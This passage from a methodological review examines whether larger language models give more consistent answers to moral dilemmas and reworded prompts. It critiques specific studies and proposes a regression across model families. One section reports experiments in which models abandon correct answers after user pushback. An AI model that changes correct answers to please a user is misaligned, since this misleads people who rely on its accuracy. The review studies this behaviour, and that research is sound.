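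Oh and Demberg found that a model that always chose the same option appeared to prefer some kinds of people to others, because the program that generated the scenarios had distributed the options unevenly. Where the two cases differed in the number of people saved, Case 1 saved the larger group 75% of the time. A model that always replied "Case 1" would therefore appear to prefer saving more people, with a difference in probability of 0.5. For the same reason, it would also appear to prefer pets to humans and the elderly to the young.

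This flaw could create a trend with size. If small models tend to choose one label and large models tend to choose by the content of the options, the small models will appear to have preferences far from human ones. The measured distance from humans will then fall as models rely less on the label. In Oh and Demberg's own balanced scenarios, two versions of the open model OLMo chose Case 2 in 96% and 99% of scenarios, while Llama 3.1 70B split its choices almost evenly.

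*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* refers to the 2024 study for its scenario generation and doesn't mention balancing the options. It cites Oh and Demberg's critique and predicts that other prompts would change the numbers but not the direction of the trend. It doesn't test this prediction, though running a few dozen of the models on balanced scenarios would do much to settle the question.

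Oh and Demberg also measured how often four models changed their choice after minor changes to the prompt, such as adding separators or ending the instruction with a question mark. The table compares the original prompt with each variation. "Labels swapped" exchanges the names of the two cases, and "contents swapped" exchanges the events they describe.

| Model | Average change, "Case" labels | Average change, A/B labels | Labels swapped | Contents swapped | Same choice in all 16 prompts |
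|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 65% | 52% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 10% | 78% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 39% | 43% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 37% | 19% | 12.6% |

The largest model has the lowest averages and the most scenarios with the same choice throughout, but comparing these four models can't establish that its size is the reason. The average change with "Case" labels falls by 14 points from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B, although the two have nearly the same number of parameters. That drop is almost half of the total decline from 48% to 16%, and it must come from something other than size, such as data or tuning.

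The ranking also depends on which variations the researchers included. Mistral 7B's average depends heavily on the one variation that swapped the contents. Without it, the average would be 10% for Mistral 7B and 16% for Llama 3.1 70B, so the model with a tenth of the parameters would appear more consistent. Oh and Demberg attribute Mistral's results to a preference for one label, but a preference for one position fits the figures better, because a model that always chose the same label would change its choice of outcome under both swaps.

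All four models ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some of these changes are sampling noise. The models did much better on easy cases, where they could either kill people or swerve to avoid everyone. They chose accurately in these cases across the different prompts, which shows that they could follow the instructions. Misunderstanding the task therefore does not fully explain their instability on the dilemmas.

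### Model groups in the two negation audits

Elkins and Chun's two audits compare groups of models instead of fitting a line. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, the average swing between framings was 0.81 for eight open-source models and 0.36 for both the American and the Chinese commercial models. This made the open-source models 2.2 times as fragile (95% interval 1.7 to 3.0).

The paper concludes that "alignment investment, and not parameter count, likely determines robustness". Its main evidence against size is the weak rank correlation of −0.26 (p = 0.36). But it doesn't measure alignment investment, such as the amount of preference data or money a developer spent. In practice, it uses commercial status as a proxy, which is only loosely related to robustness. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had a swing of 0.71, the same as two of the open-source models.

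The comparison also can't hold size constant, because all eight open-source models are small (the largest has 7 billion parameters). According to the audit's checklist for practitioners, commercial models outperform "larger open-source models", but the open-source group has no large models. The audit puts its large open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, in the Chinese commercial group.

The correlation with size is uncertain. Its p-value would fit a sample of about 14 models, so the correlation may leave out some of the 23. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3. The audit's appendix lists each model's score and size tier, from "tiny" to "large", which allows a second calculation. The open-source models are all in the same tier, so the row for that group uses the parameter counts in their names instead.

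| Models | Number | Rank correlation of size and swing |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 23 | −0.55 |
| Open-source group only | 8 | +0.14 |
| Commercial groups only | 15 | +0.17 |

This is close to the pattern in the Simpson example. Across all the models, larger ones swing less, and the relationship is stronger than the one the paper reports. Within each group, the correlation is small, positive and indistinguishable from zero. The overall relationship comes from the gap between the small open models and all the others, so we can't tell from these data whether size reduces fragility.

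The tiers are also a crude measure of size. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has hundreds of billions of parameters, is in the "small" tier. The "tiny" tier contains both Grok 4.1, whose size is undisclosed, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun are more cautious about the same kind of comparison, warning that their model groups differ in scale, access, compression and serving all at once, and that openness and origin are only descriptive labels. They say the fragility of the small open models is a finding about their sample and doesn't support a general claim about open-weight models. They still suggest that training choices matter more than scale, pointing to large flagship models with moderate fragility.

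Qwen3-8B illustrates the problem with the groups. It has open weights and 8 billion parameters, but the 16-model audit places it with the Chinese commercial models because of its origin and how it was served. Its swing in that audit is 0.34, while a compressed version averages about 0.78 in a chart in the 23-model audit. This difference is nearly as large as the gap between the open and commercial groups. The audits don't explain it, but it could come from compression, serving or data processing.

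### A comparison of ten small models

Comparing only small open models avoids differences between open and commercial ones. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models with 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters on five classification and reasoning benchmarks. They reworded each prompt, reordered its instructions, added examples or changed its framing. They then measured the spread, which is the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy across these versions.

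On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the rank correlation between model size and spread was +0.26 (p = 0.47). A positive value means larger models were less steady. The correlation ranged from −0.24 to +0.47 on the other four benchmarks, and none of the five was statistically significant.

The null result doesn't rule out a strong effect of size, because with ten models a correlation of +0.26 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.45 to +0.77. The correlation falls to +0.12 without one model, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that has a spread of 0.92. The sizes also span less than a factor of eight, so the study can't show whether a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would be steadier.

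Differences between developers were often larger. On SST-2, the spread was 0.08 for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 0.50 for Mistral 7B. Both Qwen models were among the steadiest on that benchmark, and both Gemma models were among the least steady on a test of school science. Karmakar and Chatterjee don't treat this as proof that family matters, since they had only one or two models from most families. Their questions have correct answers, so the results may not apply to moral dilemmas.

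*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern for moral questions. It measures robustness as how little a model's ratings vary when it answers repeatedly in the same role, which is closer to a resampling baseline than to framing invariance. Robustness varied by more than a factor of ten across 15 models and was much higher in Claude models than in the other five families. Because robustness depended on family and not on size, the paper attributes the differences to training after pretraining. However, pretraining data also differs between families, and the paper's reasoning doesn't rule it out as a cause.

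The shift in ratings from one role to another, which is closer to a framing effect, varied much less between models. It did not depend on family and had only a mild trend with size within families. A study could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the importance of family depending on whether it measured random variation or the effect of context.

### What to put on the horizontal axis

Researchers also have to decide what counts as size. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, one of the models in Elkins and Chun's first audit, has 235 billion total parameters but only about 22 billion active ones, so it is larger than a conventional 70B model by the first count and smaller by the second. If most of the large models on a chart are mixtures of experts, switching from total to active parameters divides their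 plotted sizes by about ten and can considerably change the slope of consistency against size.

Total parameters are a better guide to how much a model can store, and active parameters to how much computation it performs per token. Neither reflects how long it trained. A common approximation for training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

By this formula, an 8B model trained on 36 trillion tokens took about twice as much compute as a 70B model trained on 2 trillion. If the 8B model changes its answers less often, that is evidence against consistency increasing with parameter count, but for it increasing with compute. Unlike parameter count, compute accounts for the amount of training data, but it ignores the quality of the data and the tuning, and developers often don't publish the token counts needed to calculate it.

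Some studies use a benchmark score instead of model size. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two states of the world they preferred, taken from a list of 500, and tested whether each model's choices fitted a single ranking. They write that coherence "emerges with scale". But their captions describe the same trends as changes with capability, and their chart of contradictory choices plots the models by score on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge.

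Benchmark scores are available even for closed models, so using them avoids having to guess model size. However, a score reflects data, tuning and release date as well as size, so it can't separate the effect of size from other differences between developers. A trend against MMLU shows that models with higher scores also have more coherent preferences. The two measures may even be related because both require a model to choose between lettered options, and a model that handles letters poorly would do badly on both.

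The main measure of coherence in that chart is how rarely a model's preferences form a cycle, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices form a cycle 25% of the time, and Mazeika and colleagues found a rate below 1% for the largest models. But sharper answers reduce cycles even if the underlying ranking stays the same, so a more capable model could appear far more coherent only because it is more decisive. Suppose three outcomes are spaced one unit of log-odds apart. At a sharpness of 1, sampled choices between them form a cycle 12.7% of the time, and raising the sharpness to 4 reduces this to 0.06%.

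Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, also found fewer cycles in more capable models. They tested 20 models from 10 providers and had each model carry out the tasks it chose. They replaced MMLU with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, because many of their models were near the top of the MMLU scale. When scores bunch together at the top, a chart can't show whether coherence still changes among the strongest models.

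The consistency measure can also reach a ceiling. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to some of each model's choices and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were 93.6% accurate for Qwen3.5-9B and 93.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which is many times larger, and all seven models fell between 93.4% and 95.6%. Size may not matter for preferences of this kind, or the test may be too easy to separate the models.

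Whatever the axis, researchers can check how much a trend depends on one developer by removing each model family in turn and refitting the line. Wang and colleagues did this for another trend they found, that more capable models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task. The correlation was weakest without Google's Gemini models, at 0.49 (p = 0.05), and a rank correlation on the same data was 0.40 (p = 0.11). The trend kept its direction but was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. In the Simpson example, this check would expose the problem, because removing either family changes the slope from −8.7 to +2. With more families, the check can fail, because the trend remains after one family is removed if the large models in the others were also tuned more heavily.

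## Comparisons within one model family

Comparing models from a single family removes most of the differences between developers that distort trends pooled across families. A size ladder is a set of models from one family that ideally differ only in size. Few real ladders meet this ideal, and many have only two to five models, so a trend along one is often weaker evidence than it looks.

### What a size ladder holds fixed

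Models in a family usually share a developer, a prompt format and much of their training data, but the developer may have built them in different ways. Aamir and Bin Adil included Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters in their study of pushback on factual answers, and they point out that Meta didn't pretrain the two smaller ones from scratch. Meta pruned the 8B model, removing parts of it, and then trained what was left to match the token probabilities of the 8B model and a 70B one.

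This shared origin could hide an effect of size, because the small models may inherit the large model's tendency to keep or change its answers. It could also create a false one, because pruning removed the most from the smallest model and further training may not have repaired all the damage. Alibaba pretrained each size of Qwen2.5 separately, so those models are better suited to comparing sizes.

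Separately pretrained models in one family can still differ in how much text the developer trained them on and how it tuned them. Even the same two tuning stages had very different effects on the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2. The largest model in a family may also be a mixture of experts while the others are not.

EleutherAI built the Pythia suite to remove differences in data, training eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. It also published copies of each model saved during training, so researchers can compare sizes at equal computation or equal data. For example, the 12B model after 25 billion tokens had used about as much computation as the 1B model after 300 billion.

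However, these are base models, which often don't answer the question in a prompt. Researchers can instead compare the probabilities of the permitted answers, as Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) did in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*. But this method produces an answer even from a model that can't make sense of the question, so researchers still need to check the model's competence. Worked examples in the prompt also help base models answer, but they reduce sensitivity to wording, and in the ProSA study this reduction was greater for larger models.

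### Ladders on moral questions

Bonagiri and colleagues found that consistency on moral questions rose steadily with size across five OPT models, a pattern unlikely to be due to chance. On HellaSwag, however, the largest of these models was less consistent than the smallest, so the direction of the trend depends on the task. The score compares the meaning of whole answers, so larger base models could score higher because their wording is more predictable, even if their verdicts change just as often.

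Whether consistency rises or falls with model size can also depend on how the question is varied. Zhou and colleagues tested three Llama 2 models on the same moral dilemmas and found opposite trends for line swaps and text swaps.

The comparisons below use factual questions, school mathematics or robot videos. They can show whether increasing model size generally reduces the influence of wording or pressure, but a model may behave differently when a question has no agreed answer.

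### Rewording school mathematics

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 on school mathematics problems. It altered the wording of the problems in 13 ways, such as adding spelling errors, using slang or making sentences passive, with about 100 problems for each. The score is the share of problems on which a model's answer went from right to wrong or wrong to right.

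| Change to the problem | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word replaced by a related one | 12% | 1% | 5% |
| Casual style | 16% | 6% | 6% |
| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |
| Average of all 13 changes | 10.8% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Average without negation | 9.8% | 3.1% | 4.4% |

The score fell sharply from 8B to 70B and then levelled off. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that size helps only with superficial changes, but their evidence is mostly the result on negation, where the fall from 22% to 17% is within sampling error for 100 problems. The 70B model did much better than the 8B model when a word was replaced with a related one, which also affects meaning.

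Negation also tests something different from the other changes. Several of the negations altered the correct answer to the problem, so a model that ignored the "not" would fail. A high score on negation may show a lack of content sensitivity rather than a lack of invariance.

Higher accuracy could explain much of the improvement from 8B to 70B. If successes on the original and changed problems were independent, a model that solved 94% of the problems would score 11%, and one that solved 98% would score 4%. Better arithmetic alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one in the table.

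### Two sensitivity scores that disagree about tuning

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for changes that a model's answers don't reveal. They masked words in a question, recorded how the log-odds of the correct answer changed, and calculated the contribution of each word and combination of words. For example, "green" and "hand" together can mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. They then changed minor details of the prompt template, such as capital letters and separators, and measured how much each important contribution moved:

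relative change = |*I* − *I*′| / [(|*I*| + |*I*′|) / 2]

Here *I* is the contribution under one template and *I*′ the contribution under the other. The average of these changes is 0 if no contribution changes and 2 if every contribution reverses its sign. Across 50 open models, the average ranged from 1.27 to 1.75, and many contributions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

Within each series, larger models were less sensitive. Almost all tuned models were less sensitive than their base versions, and mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive than ordinary models, even with a similar number of active parameters. The questions covered school science and academic knowledge, but further tests with open-ended requests and real paraphrases showed the same pattern.

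This is the most useful of the ladder results for separating size from sharpness, because a uniform increase in sharpness multiplies all the contributions by roughly the same factor, which cancels out of the relative change. Sharpness alone therefore can't easily explain why the larger models scored lower. Greater knowledge could still explain this, if contributions are more stable when a model knows the answer.

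Most of the improvement was in single words and small combinations, while combinations of many words remained about as unstable as before. Moral dilemmas often depend on several facts, such as who made a promise, to whom, and what would be lost by keeping it. If the same pattern holds for moral dilemmas, increasing model size may help less with them than with questions of fact.

An earlier index gave a different result for tuning. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, found that neither more parameters nor instruction tuning necessarily reduced sensitivity to prompt wording. Their index measures how much the log-probability of a reply changes when one prompt is replaced by another with the same intent, divided by the length of the reply. On MMLU with a mixture of rewordings, tuning lowered the index from 0.82 to 0.44 for Llama 2 7B, but raised it from 0.67 to 0.89 for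 Mistral 7B and from 1.13 to 1.41 for OLMo 7B. It hardly changed the index for Llama 3 8B.

Sharpness may account for part of the disagreement, because it doesn't cancel out of this index. In the earlier example, where a rewording changed the favoured answer on one dilemma in ten, raising a model's sharpness from 1 to 4 cut its sampled flip rate from 45% to 18%. If the model always gives its favoured answer, the same change raises the index from 0.17 to 0.22. The sharper model would therefore appear more sensitive on the index but less sensitive on sampled flips, although the framing shifts are identical.

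### Paraphrased goals for a robot

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, 2026) report that sensitivity to wording tends to rise with model size. They showed models a robot's attempt at a task, such as putting a radish in a bowl, and asked for a progress score from 1 to 5. They described the goal in several equivalent ways and counted how often the same attempt received a failing score (1 or 2) under one description and a passing score (4 or 5) under another.

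| Model | Words replaced | Sentence restructured | Goal described instead of action, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 7.6% | 16.8% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 15.3% | 19.2% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 20.3% | 22.8% | 25.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.9% | 16.2% | 20.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.8% | 29.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.3% | 47.3% | 55.7% |
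| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.1% | 33.5% | 35.7% |

The results vary more than the paper's summary suggests. Contradictions increase with size in Gemma 3, follow no steady order in Qwen3-VL, and decrease from Llama 4 Scout to the larger Maverick. The largest Qwen model, at 235B, is also a mixture of experts, so the step up to it changes the architecture as well as the size. Qin and colleagues' findings suggest that such a model would be more sensitive. Among the three smaller Qwen models, the 32B one has the fewest contradictions under two of the three kinds of rewording.

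The measure also depends on how often a model uses the middle of the scale. A score of 3 counts as neither failure nor success, so a model that often gives a 3 has fewer chances to contradict itself. If larger models choose extreme scores more often, they could contradict themselves more often even if wording affects them no more than it affects smaller models.

Training had a larger effect than size in this study. When Jeung and colleagues trained the 4B Qwen model with a penalty for giving different scores to equivalent descriptions, its contradictions fell from 20.0% to 5.7% under the most demanding rewordings. Its scores also became much more accurate, so it hadn't become more consistent by giving the same score whatever the robot did.

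### Pushback and pressure from users

The table shows how often a correct answer became wrong after pushback, and how often a wrong answer became correct, for the two ladders in Aamir and Bin Adil's study.

| Model | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17.9% | 3.6% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.0% | 7.9% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23.7% | 13.3% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% | 19.4% | 0.9 |
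| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.1% | 22.9% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.6% | 9.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2% | 17.8% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 33.3% | 1.0 |

In both families, the ratio falls at every step, but the rate of abandoning correct answers rises from the smallest model to the next and then falls. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, that rate decreases by about a sixth, while the rate of correcting wrong answers increases more than sixfold. Most of the fall in the ratio therefore comes from larger models finding the right answer when asked to reconsider, which probably requires knowledge more than firmness.

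The questions also differed between models, because a model can abandon a correct answer only if it first gave one. One comparison of two kinds of pushback used 61 questions for the 0.5B Qwen model and 339 for the 14B one. If the smallest model answered mainly the easiest questions correctly, its low rate of 17.9% may overstate its resistance to pressure. A study of moral answers would have the same problem if it counted flips only on dilemmas where each model first gave the expected answer.

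Among the larger models, plain doubt changed more correct answers than an emotional appeal did in Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, but fewer in Llama 3.1 8B. A study that used only emotional appeals could therefore reach a different conclusion about which family is more stable.

Koneru and colleagues found no steady improvement with size under another kind of pressure. They asked 19 models to rate scientists' confidence in 770 claims from US climate assessments, on a scale from "low" to "very high". In one condition, the prompt included only the claim and a user's remark that researchers supported an incorrect rating. Gemma 3 270M chose the correct rating 54.2% of the time, the 1B and 4B versions never did, and the 12B version did so 26.9% of the time.

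The smallest model probably seems resistant to the user's remark only because it gives the same rating regardless of the claim. The correct rating was "high" for 415 of the 770 claims, so a model that always chose "high" would score 53.9%. The 270M model scored 54.2% both with and without the remark. If that model is excluded, the remaining Gemma results look like a possible improvement with size.

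A model can also give a concentrated distribution over the four ratings without being robust. The 4B Gemma model had one of the most concentrated distributions, yet it never resisted this kind of pressure. Concentration also varied between models of the same size, as in the earlier comparisons of base and tuned models. The distribution from a 32B version of Qwen distilled from a reasoning model was about three times as spread out as that from the ordinary tuned version of the same size.

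### How little a short ladder proves

If size has no effect but the models in a family still differ slightly for other reasons, every order of their flip rates is equally likely. With *n* models there are *n*! possible orders, and in only one does the flip rate fall with each increase in size.

| Number of sizes | Chance of a steady fall | Chance of a steady trend in either direction |
|---|---|---|
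| 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1 |
| 3 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 |
| 4 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 12 |
| 5 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 60 |

A researcher who tests three independent families, each with three sizes, has a 42% chance of finding at least one steady fall even if size has no effect. Trying several rewordings or scores raises that chance further. The results for the two Gemma models in the robot study agree across all three kinds of rewording, but a comparison of only two models is weak evidence about larger Gemma models in general.

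Even ten thousand dilemmas could show only that a family's 70B model changes its answers less often than its 8B model, not that size is the reason, because two training runs at the same size would also produce somewhat different models. Training each size several times from different random starting points would show how large those differences are, but few research groups can afford it.

The choice of the smallest model in a comparison can also create a trend. In the Qwen2.5 results, the rate of abandoning correct answers falls with each increase in size across the four models from 1.5B to 14B. Four rates in random order would have a 1 in 24 chance of doing this. The pattern no longer holds when the 0.5B model is included.

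A comparison of only a few model sizes can just as easily hide a real effect. Suppose the flip rate truly falls by 2 percentage points from each size to the next, and each model departs from this trend by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. Across three models, the measured flip rate would fall at both steps only slightly more than half the time. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites a comparison by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation of scores across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7B version of Llama 2 to 0.156 for the 70B version. Two sizes are too few to show that larger models are generally more sensitive to the prompt, or to rule out that size modestly reduces this sensitivity.

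### A regression that combines several ladders

A better analysis combines ladders from several families while using only the differences within each family to estimate the effect of size. Its outcome is the log-odds ℓ that a model gives to one of the two actions in a dilemma, under one variant of the question:

ℓ = *F* + *bx* + *ct* + *v*(*G* + *ex* + *gt* + *hxt*) + *u* + *w*

The terms are:

- *x* is the base-10 logarithm of model size, centred on the average, and *t* is 0 for a base model and 1 for its tuned version.
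- *v* is −½ for the original variant and +½ for the reworded one.
- *F* is each family's own starting level, and *G* is its own framing shift. *b* and *c* let the average answer change with size and tuning.
- *e* is the change in the average framing shift for a tenfold increase in size among base models. *g* is the change due to tuning in a model of average size, and *h* is the difference between the size effects in tuned and base models.
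- *u* is a random effect for the item, which represents how far a model's lean on that dilemma departs from its average. *w* is a random effect for the combination of item and variant.

Both *F* and *G* are necessary. Giving each family its own starting level accounts for some families favouring an action more than others, but not for some being more sensitive to wording. Without *G*, the estimate of *e* would again mix differences in size with differences between developers. Emotional pushback has opposite effects in Qwen and Llama, which shows that differences between developers can be large.

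The item-by-variant effect *w* matters because a paraphrase may raise the lean on one dilemma and lower it on another. The average shift could then be zero even though the wording affects every answer. Sadrieh found that such interactions between a prompt's wording and the particular example accounted for an average of 54% of the variation per example, in tests of four models that were not about morality. The typical framing shift for an item should therefore include both parts:

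typical framing shift = √(*D*² + 2σ²)

where *D* is the average shift, *G* + *ex* + *gt* + *hxt*, and σ is the standard deviation of *w*. The regression has to let the standard deviations of *u* and *w* change with family, size and tuning. Otherwise it would miss any change in how strongly wording affects individual dilemmas, or in how strongly the model distinguishes one dilemma from another.

The dilemmas should appear with both option orders and with the letters exchanged, so that a preference for one letter doesn't count as a lean. The analysis should give each pretrained model its own random deviation in lean and framing shift, since thousands of answers from one model are still evidence about one model. Four families of four sizes give 16 pretrained models, and estimating four family shifts and one common size effect leaves 11 degrees of freedom. The base and tuned versions of a model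 count as one pretraining run, as do a model and its pruned versions.

### Estimates that would point to size, tuning or sharpness

The next table shows the results the regression would give in three imaginary cases. Each cell gives the typical framing shift, followed by the standard deviation of the model's leans across dilemmas, both in log-odds.

| Cause of the lower flip rate | Small base | Large base | Small tuned | Large tuned |
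|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.0, 2.0 | 0.5, 2.0 | 1.0, 2.0 | 0.5, 2.0 |
| Tuning | 1.0, 2.0 | 1.0, 2.0 | 0.5, 2.0 | 0.5, 2.0 |
| Sharpness alone | 1.0, 2.0 | 2.0, 4.0 | 2.0, 4.0 | 4.0, 8.0 |

If size is the cause, the framing shift shrinks relative to the spread of leans as models get larger, in both base and tuned versions. If tuning is the cause, the relative shift is smaller in the tuned version than in the base version at each size, but doesn't change with size among the base models.

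If only sharpness changes, the shift and the spread grow by the same factor, so the shift is half the spread in every cell. The variance ratio is based on the same comparison. A researcher who looked only at the interaction between variant and size would see the framing shift rise from 1.0 to 2.0 among the base models and conclude that larger models are more sensitive to wording. Sampled flip rates would usually fall at the same time, so a researcher who looked only at flip rates would conclude that larger models are less sensitive.

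The framing shift might also shrink with size among tuned models but not among base models. This could happen because tuning works better on larger models, or because the developer used more or better tuning data for them. Researchers could separate these explanations by applying one tuning recipe to every size in a family such as Pythia. A recipe that suits the 12-billion-parameter model may suit the 70-million-parameter one badly, so they would need to repeat the test with other recipes.

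Like the variance ratio, this analysis needs the answer probabilities and works best when a model answers without reasoning first. It also requires a base version of each model, which the developers of most large commercial models don't provide.
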